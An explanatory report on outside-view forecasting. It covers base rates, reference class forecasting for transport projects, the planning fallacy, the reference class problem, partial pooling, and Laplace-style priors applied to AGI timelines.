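# Outside-view arguments and their limits: base rates, expert opinion and trends in forecasting

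## What is an outside-view argument?

An outside-view argument is a forecast based on something other than the details of the case itself. Someone forecasting how long a new railway will take to build can take the inside view, by studying its route, plans and contractors, or the outside view in its original, narrow sense, by looking up how long earlier railways took. Writers on forecasting have since stretched the term to cover forecasts based on expert opinion and trends. The idea began in the psychology of judgement in the 1970s, spread to the planning of large projects, and is now common in arguments about future technology, especially artificial intelligence.

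### The curriculum team

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. The team included experienced teachers, some of his students, and Seymour Fox, a dean of education and an expert in curriculum development. After a year of Friday meetings they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

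Kahneman then asked Fox to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and were once at the same stage. Fox said about 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had needed less than seven more years or more than ten. When asked how the present team compared, Fox rated it a little below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was among the optimistic ones.

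The team argued for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left both the team and the country. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints an earlier telling with the same figures. In that version, the people in the room had professional training in the logic of forecasting, and they stopped talking about Fox's numbers even though none of them disputed that the numbers applied to their project.

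Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke, and does not offer the story as evidence that the outside view works. Fox was also speaking from memory, without a proper survey. The story is more useful for showing how the team arrived at two years. Its members knew how many chapters they had planned and how long the first two had taken, and the cautious ones probably added a few months. But the first chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team wrote them when its enthusiasm was highest. And no one could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials that later delayed the work.

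Each such mishap is unlikely and so is easy to leave out of a plan, but the chance that at least one will happen can be high. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of delaying a project, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A forecaster who works from the plan has to think of each mishap separately, whereas other teams' completion times already include the delays from whatever went wrong.

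### The definitions

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky set out the distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that a journal published in 1979. They separated two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels sell. They called a forecast based on the components of the problem the "internal approach" and one based on the outcomes of similar cases the "external approach".

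The names "inside view" and "outside view" came later, and accounts of their origin differ slightly. Kahneman credits himself and Tversky, while Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, says in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman came up with them in about 1993. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. By its definition, someone taking the outside view looks at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects" and does not try to foresee the course of the project.

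That class of cases is called the reference class. Suppose Fox had ten teams in mind and four of them gave up. The ten teams are the reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the class, so the base rate of failure here is four in ten. If we know nothing else about an eleventh team, our starting forecast is a 40% chance that it will fail.

Calibration is the match, over a whole run of forecasts, between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of fifty new teams a 40% chance of failure is well calibrated if about twenty fail. One who gave each team 10%, and then watched twenty fail, was overconfident. Good calibration on its own is a fairly modest achievement, because the forecaster who said 40% every time may have had no idea which teams were weak.

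The same test works for ranges. If people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the right answer, the answer should fall outside about 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters were an exception, since their ranges for the next day's temperature missed about as often as they should. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and quick feedback, which few other forecasters get. A meteorologist sees the same pattern of signs many times, followed by different weather on different days, and so learns the distribution.

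### Putting the details back

Forecasters who take the outside view set the details of a case aside at first, but can use them later. Kahneman describes the base rate as an anchor from which to adjust, and the 1977 report has a procedure for this adjustment, an early form of what is now called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the particular case, judges how predictable such cases are, and then moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average.

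The report's worked example is a publisher with a promising manuscript. Books of that type sell 4,000 copies on average, and the publisher's hunch is that this one will sell 12,000. Shown pairs of manuscripts, the publisher expects to pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the figure to run from zero at chance level to one at perfection: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. They use the result as a rough stand-in for the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The corrected forecast keeps six tenths of the distance between the average and the hunch:

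4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

This movement towards the average is called shrinkage. The publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book, however good the manuscript seems, if they have no ability to predict sales, but could keep their original guess if they predicted sales perfectly.

Details also narrow the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 leaves the range 92% as wide, and even the publisher's 0.6 leaves it 80% as wide.

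Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically. They also acknowledged the obvious objection that a forecaster who always shrinks predictions towards the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good.

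### Records, experts and trends

Outside-view arguments in the broad sense come in three main kinds, and each depends on a different link between past and future.

An outside-view argument assumes that whatever produced the outcomes of similar past cases is still at work and applies to the present case. For the curriculum team, this meant assuming that its project was the same kind of undertaking as the ones Fox remembered. The assumption can be wrong because the world has changed or because the forecaster has chosen the wrong class of cases, and people often disagree about which class is right. Some questions have few or no similar past cases to consult. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found.

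A forecaster who relies on expert opinion assumes that the experts have learned something from the past that bears on the question, and that their answers reflect it. The argument also depends on a base rate that people seldom state, which is how often experts of this kind have been right about questions of this kind. Fox's example shows that an expert's forecast can fail to reflect what the expert knows. In a single meeting, he gave about two years when asked for a forecast and seven to ten when asked how long similar projects had taken, and only the second answer drew on his expertise.

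Trend extrapolation needs only one series of measurements, not a collection of separate cases. It assumes that the same causes will keep changing the quantity at the same pace and that it will not reach a limit. The early literature did not count this as an outside view. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) lists extrapolating current trends among the habits of executives who take the *inside* view, along with studying the plan and imagining how the work will go. The curriculum team extrapolated in this way when it projected the pace of two chapters onto a whole book.

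Still, there is a reason trends came to be treated as outside-view evidence. One team's progress over two chapters is a detail of the case, but twenty years of figures from a whole industry are closer to a record because they already include many setbacks and recoveries. Kahneman and Tversky also proposed using a trend of this kind. To forecast England's share of a future transport market, they suggested starting from its present shares in many technologies and adjusting for the long-term change in its position in world trade.

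### One name for many practices

The terms reached debates about future technology early. The economist Hanson (2005) applied the original idea to innovation in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a post to a mailing list for futurists. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. He quoted a review of Kahneman and Tversky's work that reported Kahneman and Lovallo's claim that, given equal intelligence and skill, the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate.

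Sixteen years later Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that the term "outside view" had come to do more harm than good. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with someone's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the rapid rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it), so we must use the outside view to understand one. Kokotajlo thought this exactly backwards, because it would take experience of many past takeoffs to make the outside view effective.

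He listed the practices that people called "outside view", working from memory of hundreds of conversations. The table gives the main ones and the kind of argument each one is.

| Practice | What the forecaster does | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Takes the frequency of similar events in similar situations | Record of similar cases |
| Trend extrapolation | Continues a series, such as world economic output | Trend |
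| Deference to the many | Adopts an expert survey, a market price or conventional wisdom | Expert opinion, loosely |
| "Foxy" aggregation | Averages several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | A mixture |
| Bias correction | Moves an estimate to offset a suspected bias | None, unless a record sets the size of the move |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Marks a claim down because it sounds like science fiction | None, unless someone has counted how such claims turn out |
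| Priors | Calls an event unlikely from the start | A record, if the prior comes from one |

His list of practices called "inside view" was just as mixed. It included detailed causal models, subject expertise, vivid imagining and deference to a few trusted people. It also included trend extrapolation, when there was an argument for choosing that trend. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive was on both lists.

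Kokotajlo thought each of these practices was appropriate in some situations. His main complaint was that people who say "on the outside view" claim the research support for reference class forecasting when they are using methods the research never examined. For example, someone who suspects a bias towards early dates may move an estimate later "in accordance with the outside view", but choose the size of the change by intuition and not look for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He proposed dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead.

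Writers on LessWrong were still linking to *Taboo “Outside View”* in 2026, though some readers there think it goes too far. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, one reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody wants to abolish those words. The reviewer added that the slogan had tended to make conversations worse, and preferred a milder rule that people say which method they mean and ask others which they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by the stronger version. Both were relying only on personal experience, and Kokotajlo suggested polling the community.

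Another reviewer in the same discussion defended the distinction, arguing that practices on the outside list involve looking for patterns, while those on the inside list involve looking at mechanisms and causes. The reviewer wrote that it helps to know which sort of argument one is hearing, provided that nobody takes "outside" to mean "backed by science". This seems right, and it explains why a trend can be on either list. Once a forecaster gives a causal reason for expecting the trend to continue, part of the argument is about mechanism. The EA Forum's reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* lists two other uses of the words that this distinction does not cover. Some people contrast their private reasoning with a view that takes account of other people's disagreement, and others contrast a first-person perspective with a third-person one.

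The complaint about borrowed evidence holds whether or not people keep using the term "outside view". A study showing that base rates predict better than project managers' plans is little evidence on whether to trust a survey of experts, and even less on whether a trend will continue. This report uses "outside view" for all three kinds of argument, and also refers to each by its own name (base rate, expert judgement or trend).

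## How much more accurate are base rates than estimates built from the details of a case?

Base rates remove much of the optimism from people's forecasts. There is less evidence that they make individual forecasts more accurate. Forecasts can be right on average and still miss badly in individual cases. Suppose a planner allows ten weeks for each of two jobs, and one takes ten weeks and the other twenty. Adding five weeks to both forecasts makes them right on average, but each is now wrong by five weeks, so the average miss is as large as before.

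The correction may still be worth making. It replaces one ten-week miss with two five-week misses, which is better if long delays do disproportionate harm. Statisticians often measure error by its square, and the mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Adding the same amount to every forecast can remove the first part but doesn't change the second. In the example, the mean squared error falls from 50 to 25.

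### Predicting one's own work

Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this by asking 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. Four had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished even by their worst-case date.

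The students based their predictions on the details of their own theses, and most of the dates they gave were too early. But their predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did.

Students showed the same optimism about everyday tasks. They expected to finish school assignments in 5.8 days and took 10.7, and expected to finish jobs such as fixing a bicycle in 5.0 days and took 9.2. On average they were 74% sure of finishing the assignment by the date they predicted, but only 37% did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were only trying to look good. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it in work-related tasks too.

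To see where the optimism came from, Buehler and colleagues had another group of students think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past experiences, mostly successes.

The next experiment tested whether reminding people of their past would improve their predictions. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled the same thing, then worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that could plausibly happen, given their past experience.

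| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of miss, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling past experience barely changed students' predictions on its own. Students reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, then predicted that this time they would finish several days before it. Buehler and colleagues think people stay optimistic about their plans by explaining away past delays. Students who finished the exercise late blamed causes that were more temporary and more specific to that task than those given by students who finished on time. Someone who missed a deadline because relatives visited sees no reason to expect another delay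 when no visit is due. This excuse is harder to use when people have to describe how the usual delay could happen again.

The experiment leaves some doubt about that explanation. No group wrote a pessimistic story without recalling the past, so perhaps any story about delay would have worked. Students in the third group also did not simply predict that they would finish when they usually did. Those predictions would have been too late, since students finished this exercise earlier than they said they usually did.

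The connection removed the bias because some students were now too pessimistic and balanced those who were still too optimistic, but the average miss was still about two days. Other students, asked to predict when someone else would finish, paid more attention to that person's record, but their misses were no smaller than those of the people doing the work. They expected the exercise to take 8.5 days when it took 6.8.

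### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started a long line of research with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered about twenty studies that compared the judgement of clinicians or counsellors with a statistical rule, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break the terms of their parole. The rule was about as accurate as their judgement, or more accurate, in all but one study.

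In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and colleagues (2000) brought together 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared a rule's predictions with those of human judges. The rule was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the judges were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. Roughly half the studies were ties. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate, a modest but consistent advantage that did not depend on how experienced the judges were. Rules also take very little effort to apply.

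These studies mostly show that forecasters do better to combine the details of a case using records of past cases than using intuition. They do not show that a forecaster should ignore the details, although people often cite them in favour of base rates. A pure base rate gives every prisoner who comes up for parole the same chance of reoffending, whereas a statistical rule uses details such as age and previous convictions, and takes from past cases only how much weight each detail should have. Accuracy is also only part of what matters in a clinic, where missing an illness can do far more harm than a false alarm.

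### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into an official method for public works. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006), he reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Forecasts had not improved over the 70 years for which he had data. He attributed the overruns to optimism or to planners deliberately understating costs to win approval. Errors from poor data and models, he argued, would have fallen about equally on both sides of zero and shrunk as methods improved. A forecast based on actual outcomes corrects for both optimism and deliberate understatement, though planners who understate costs on purpose have no reason to want one.

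In 2004 the British government adopted a version of the three-step method that Flyvbjerg (2004) had prepared with the consultancy COWI in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*.

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, which must be broad enough to give usable statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. For British rail schemes, Flyvbjerg used 46 completed projects from eight countries, including urban, intercity and high-speed lines. Only three were British. He found no significant difference between them and the rest, but acknowledged that three projects were too few to test this well.

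Flyvbjerg then found the distribution of outcomes by comparing each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with its budget at the time of the decision to build. In the rail class, 40% of projects overran by no more than 33%, and 80% overran by no more than 57%.

Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution. In the British version, the forecaster decides how much risk of an overrun to accept and adds the matching percentage, called the "uplift", to the estimate. Since 80% of rail projects overran by 57% or less, adding 57% leaves a 20% chance of exceeding the new estimate.

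| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk | Uplift for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 83% |

A planner who estimates a railway at £500 million and accepts a 20% risk would therefore budget £500 million × 1.57 = £785 million. The budget would be £700 million at a 50% risk and £840 million at a 10% risk. The worked example in the British guidance mistakenly raises a £300 million rail estimate to £504 million at a 20% risk. The correct uplift of 57% gives £471 million, while £504 million matches the 68% uplift for a 10% risk. Flyvbjerg's 2006 article repeats the mistake.

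This is only partly an outside view. The engineers work out the £500 million from the details of the scheme, and past projects supply only the multiplier. Every rail scheme gets the same multiplier, so if one scheme's estimate is twice another's, it is still twice as high after the uplift. The uplift can correct a shared bias towards low estimates, but it does not help predict which scheme will overrun most.

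The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the official uplifts, Arup estimated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh opened a shortened tram route in 2014, late and far over budget. Arup was right to expect a higher cost than the promoter did, but the city changed its plans too much for anyone to check the accuracy of the £400 million figure.

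Planners can ask for a lower uplift if they have evidence that their project is less risky than the others, but this can let optimism back in. Flyvbjerg's guidance says that placing a project in the distribution involves some intuition. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls for a critical test of whether any such reduction is objective. An article on the LSE blog criticised the government's handling of HS2, the high-speed railway from London, where officials started from the highest suggested uplift and then reduced it as they listed risks and planned how to deal with them. The uplift exists because plans are optimistic, so officials were in effect using the plan to cancel the correction for its own optimism.

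### Does the method work on real projects?

The experiments Flyvbjerg cites support the method less strongly than he claims. In one, students expected on average to outperform 84% of their classmates. A second group gave ratings 20% lower after answering questions about their own and their classmates' entrance scores. Like the Canadian experiments, this shows less optimism on average, but it does not show whether each student's forecast got closer to the result.

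In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with the usual alternatives. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with random delays and costs, and earned value management, which projects the final cost from progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

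*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) lists further studies that favour reference class forecasting, including one of 420 building projects in Turkey, where it was the most accurate method in the early stages, and two of British offshore wind farms, with nine and ten projects. Oxford Global Projects holds Flyvbjerg's database, so it is not a neutral judge. Even so, its review concludes that the method beats others only when the past projects are similar and numerous enough and the projects themselves are large enough. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar, settled on six properties, and tested the method on 52 real projects. They used cross-validation, forecasting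 projects they had left out when fitting the method.

Reference class forecasting also produced an inaccurate cost estimate for a large Danish public project that Tim Neerup Themsen (2019) followed. One bad forecast is weak evidence against the method, because some projects are expected to fall in the tails of the distribution, but it does show that using the official procedure does not guarantee a good estimate. A list of successful case studies is no stronger as evidence that the method works.

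The most heated dispute is over how to define an overrun. In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that Flyvbjerg had exaggerated both the size of overruns and the role of bias and deception. He measured overruns from the budget at the decision to build, and projects often change after that. Overruns look much smaller when measured from the later date when a builder signs a contract. Flyvbjerg and several co-authors replied that the decision to build is the right starting point because the question is whether the people who approved the project had accurate figures. They saw changes in scope as an immediate cause of overruns, but thought the deeper cause was the failure to allow for those changes.

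Flyvbjerg's starting point for measuring overruns seems right for someone deciding whether to approve a railway. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have a point about what the number means. If a city adds two stations after approval, part of the "overrun" pays for those stations. An uplift is also only valid for estimates made at the same stage, and in the same way, as those in the reference class. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) report in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* that the official British uplift for roads at final approval was 3%, while Oxford Global Projects found an average overrun of 22% at that stage. The figures probably differ because planners apply the 3% to estimates that already include money for identified risks, whereas the 22% is measured from estimates that don't.

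### What twenty years of British uplifts have shown

Britain has used uplifts long enough to provide some evidence of its own. In a covering note to its *Optimism bias study* (2017), which examined rail projects, the Department for Transport said that with the uplifts and contingencies then in use, estimates rose by only 7% on average from one project stage to another. This is encouraging, but it is again an average, so there could still have been large misses in both directions. Flyvbjerg also warned that builders may use up a generous reserve simply because it is there, so a project can finish close to its uplifted budget even if the forecast was wrong.

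By 2020 the reference class had grown from 46 rail projects to 355, and the median overrun was 19%, less than half the 40% uplift that the 2004 guidance gave for an even chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg had expected the early figures to be too low, because the owners of badly run projects are less willing to share data. The 80th percentile hardly changed, rising from 57% to 60%. On the new figures, our planner with a £500 million estimate would budget £595 million instead of £700 million for an even chance, and £800 million instead of £785 million for a 20% risk of overrun. The early class apparently predicted bad outcomes better than typical ones, though the two datasets may treat contingency money differently.

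In the 2020 data, a few very large overruns pull the mean up to 30%, well above the median of 19%. This is a problem for the guidance, which recommended the 50% figure (the median) to investors with many projects, on the grounds that savings on some would cover overruns on others. An investor who budgeted £595 million for each of many such projects would pay an average of about £650 million per project. De Reyck and colleagues therefore recommended using the mean for economic appraisal.

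Their peer review supports the method for the early stages of a project, when planners know little about the individual risks. The reviewers thought that machine learning could do better later on, when it can be applied to detailed plans. Seventeen years after Britain adopted the method, they were still asking for two basic tests that would be more informative than another collection of past overruns. One was to compare the method's predictions with what projects had cost since 2004, and the other was to test the uplifts on projects that were not used to calculate them. The reviewers could not run these tests themselves because the data were confidential.

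More recently, an expert panel in the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) called estimates of optimism bias "of little value" unless they accurately differentiate between projects. It wanted planners to look at each scheme's geology, permissions and likely causes of delay. Similarly, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries had argued that very large allowances distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017).

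The panel overstates its case, because a uniform uplift helps a treasury estimate the cost of its whole rail programme. But the panel is right about choosing between two railways, since adding the same percentage to both doesn't show which is better value. The actuaries' objection matters when a railway competes with a road, because the railway gets the larger uplift. This makes the comparison fairer if railways really do overrun more, but it can lead to a good project being rejected if the reference class of railways is a poor match for the scheme.

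### Do good forecasters use base rates?

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from fields other than construction. People give probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events, and organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 in the simplest version.

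In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters whose explanations cited comparison classes, the tournament's name for reference classes, tended to score better. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse forecasters' written explanations and also found that the top forecasters referred to comparison classes more. Those forecasters also did more to weigh conflicting considerations.

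These correlations do not show that looking up a base rate improved the forecasts. People who look one up may also be more careful, better informed or more willing to revise their views. The questions could also explain part of the correlations, since events with a well-documented history may be easier to predict by any method.

Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course of less than an hour that taught them to use comparison classes. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by more diligent people choosing the training. But the course also taught people to average different estimates and watch for common biases, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. The researchers called for further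 work to find out which parts mattered. A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups the same questions and have only one group look up a base rate first.

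## How do you choose the class of past cases?

A forecaster who looks up a base rate has to decide which cases to count. Fox compared Kahneman's curriculum team with other curriculum teams, but he could have compared it with teams writing other books, or with teams running projects for the Israeli government. The team belonged to all of these classes, and each probably had a different failure rate.

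### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a class in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira suffer from living there, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics can be true. John Smith is English and has consumption, so the first gives him a 90% chance of getting worse there and the second a 90% chance of getting better.

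A count of English people with consumption who moved to Madeira would be more useful than either figure. But Smith also has an age, an occupation and a medical history, and every detail we add defines a smaller class with its own rate. Eventually the class contains only Smith, whose outcome we don't yet know.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is a sensible working rule, but it doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable, or which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other. For example, if nobody has collected statistics on English people with consumption, "English" and "consumptive" are both as narrow as the data allow. Averaging their rates to get 50% would be a guess, because the illness could change how English people respond to the climate in many ways.

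Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually saw it as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that an event's probability is simply how often such events happen in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main theories face their own versions of it:

- On the classical theory, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which the event happens, so the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes.
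- On the logical theory, a probability is how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which facts about Smith we include.
- On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so it depends on what we count as part of the set-up.
- On the subjective theory, a probability is a person's degree of belief, or credence. If people may believe anything so long as their numbers are consistent with each other, they never have to choose a class, but then the theory gives them no guidance. If their credences must also follow known frequencies, they have to choose whose frequencies to follow.

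Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith's chance of getting worse is 90% given that he is English and 10% given that he has consumption. These figures don't contradict each other, and there need not be a single correct figure. Hájek concedes that Smith still has to decide which figure to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating probabilities about individuals as credences instead of propensities doesn't solve the problem, because we would still need to know which facts should shape the credences.

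### Narrow classes and wide classes

Cases in a narrow class usually resemble the one being forecast more closely, but there are fewer of them. If a fraction p of n past cases failed, the standard error of that fraction is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). Four failures among ten curriculum teams give a rate of 40% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With forty failures among a hundred teams, the standard error would be about 5 points. A sample of ten thousand book projects would give a precise failure rate for books, but that rate could be far from the rate for curricula.

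Forecasters don't have to choose between the two. A method called partial pooling takes a weighted average of a small class and the larger class that contains it:

estimate = w × (small-class average) + (1 − w) × (large-class average)

w = n / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

Here n is the number of cases in the small class, σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes within it, and τ is the standard deviation of the true averages of all the small classes that make up the large one. The small class deserves more weight when it has many cases, when their outcomes are similar, or when the true averages of the small classes differ widely. The formula weights each average by the inverse of its variance as an estimate of the small class's true average. That variance is σ²/n for the small-class average and τ² for the large-class average.

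Suppose the planners of a tram line find four earlier tram lines whose costs overran by 60% on average, while the mean for all rail projects is 30%, as in the 2020 British data. If σ is 40 percentage points and τ is 20, then k is 1,600/400 = 4 and w is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the forecast overrun is 45%, halfway between the two averages. The forecast would be 36% (w = 0.2) if the planners had found only one tram line, with a 60% overrun, and 54% (w = 0.8) if they had found sixteen averaging 60%.

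This is the same kind of shrinkage as in Kahneman and Tversky's publishing example, but applied to the average of a small class instead of a publisher's hunch. It still requires some judgement, because the planners need data on several kinds of rail project to estimate τ and have to assume that trams are no more unusual than the other kinds.

Partial pooling in this form works when one class is part of another, so it can't help Smith, whose classes only overlap. With enough cases, a forecaster can instead fit a statistical rule to several features, as in the studies that followed Meehl, but someone still has to choose the cases and the features.

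### Events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, its base rate is zero in every class of past attempts. A forecast of 0% would be absurd after three attempts and may still be wrong after sixty. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this problem. The rule assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes.

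In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since heard only how much effort the field has put in and that it has not yet succeeded. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

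But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last. It is 91% if each attempt lasts a year, 83% if each lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month.

Davidson's remedy was to start from a lower chance of success. Suppose the first attempt has a chance of 1/N, as if we had already seen one success in N imaginary attempts. After n real failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + n), so the chance that it fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). For m more failures in a row, we multiply m such fractions:

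(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. Davidson's central choice was N = 300. With 64 years of failure and 16 years still to come, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. If we instead count 65 years of failure and 15 to come, the chance is 15/379, or 4.0%.

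Switching from years to months need not change the answer. The formula gives the chance as m / ((N − 1) + n + m). Switching to months multiplies m and n by 12, so multiplying N − 1 by 12 as well keeps the answer at 4.2%. The first month then gets a chance of 1/3,589.

Setting N is harder. In this model the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 attempts, so N = 300 means even odds of AGI within 299 years of 1956. Davidson used four reference classes to choose a value. The last column of the table applies the formula to each value, with 64 years of failure so far and 16 more years to come.

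| Class | What Davidson took from it | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
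| Developments that transformed work and society | Two so far | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures solved each year | 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considered all four arguments weak. The best data were for mathematical conjectures, which he thought the least relevant to AGI. Research fields trying to build ambitious technologies seemed the most relevant, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson chose values of N between 100 and 1,000, which give chances from 8.9% down to 1.5%. The report's reviewers, who included Hájek and Hanson, suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon.

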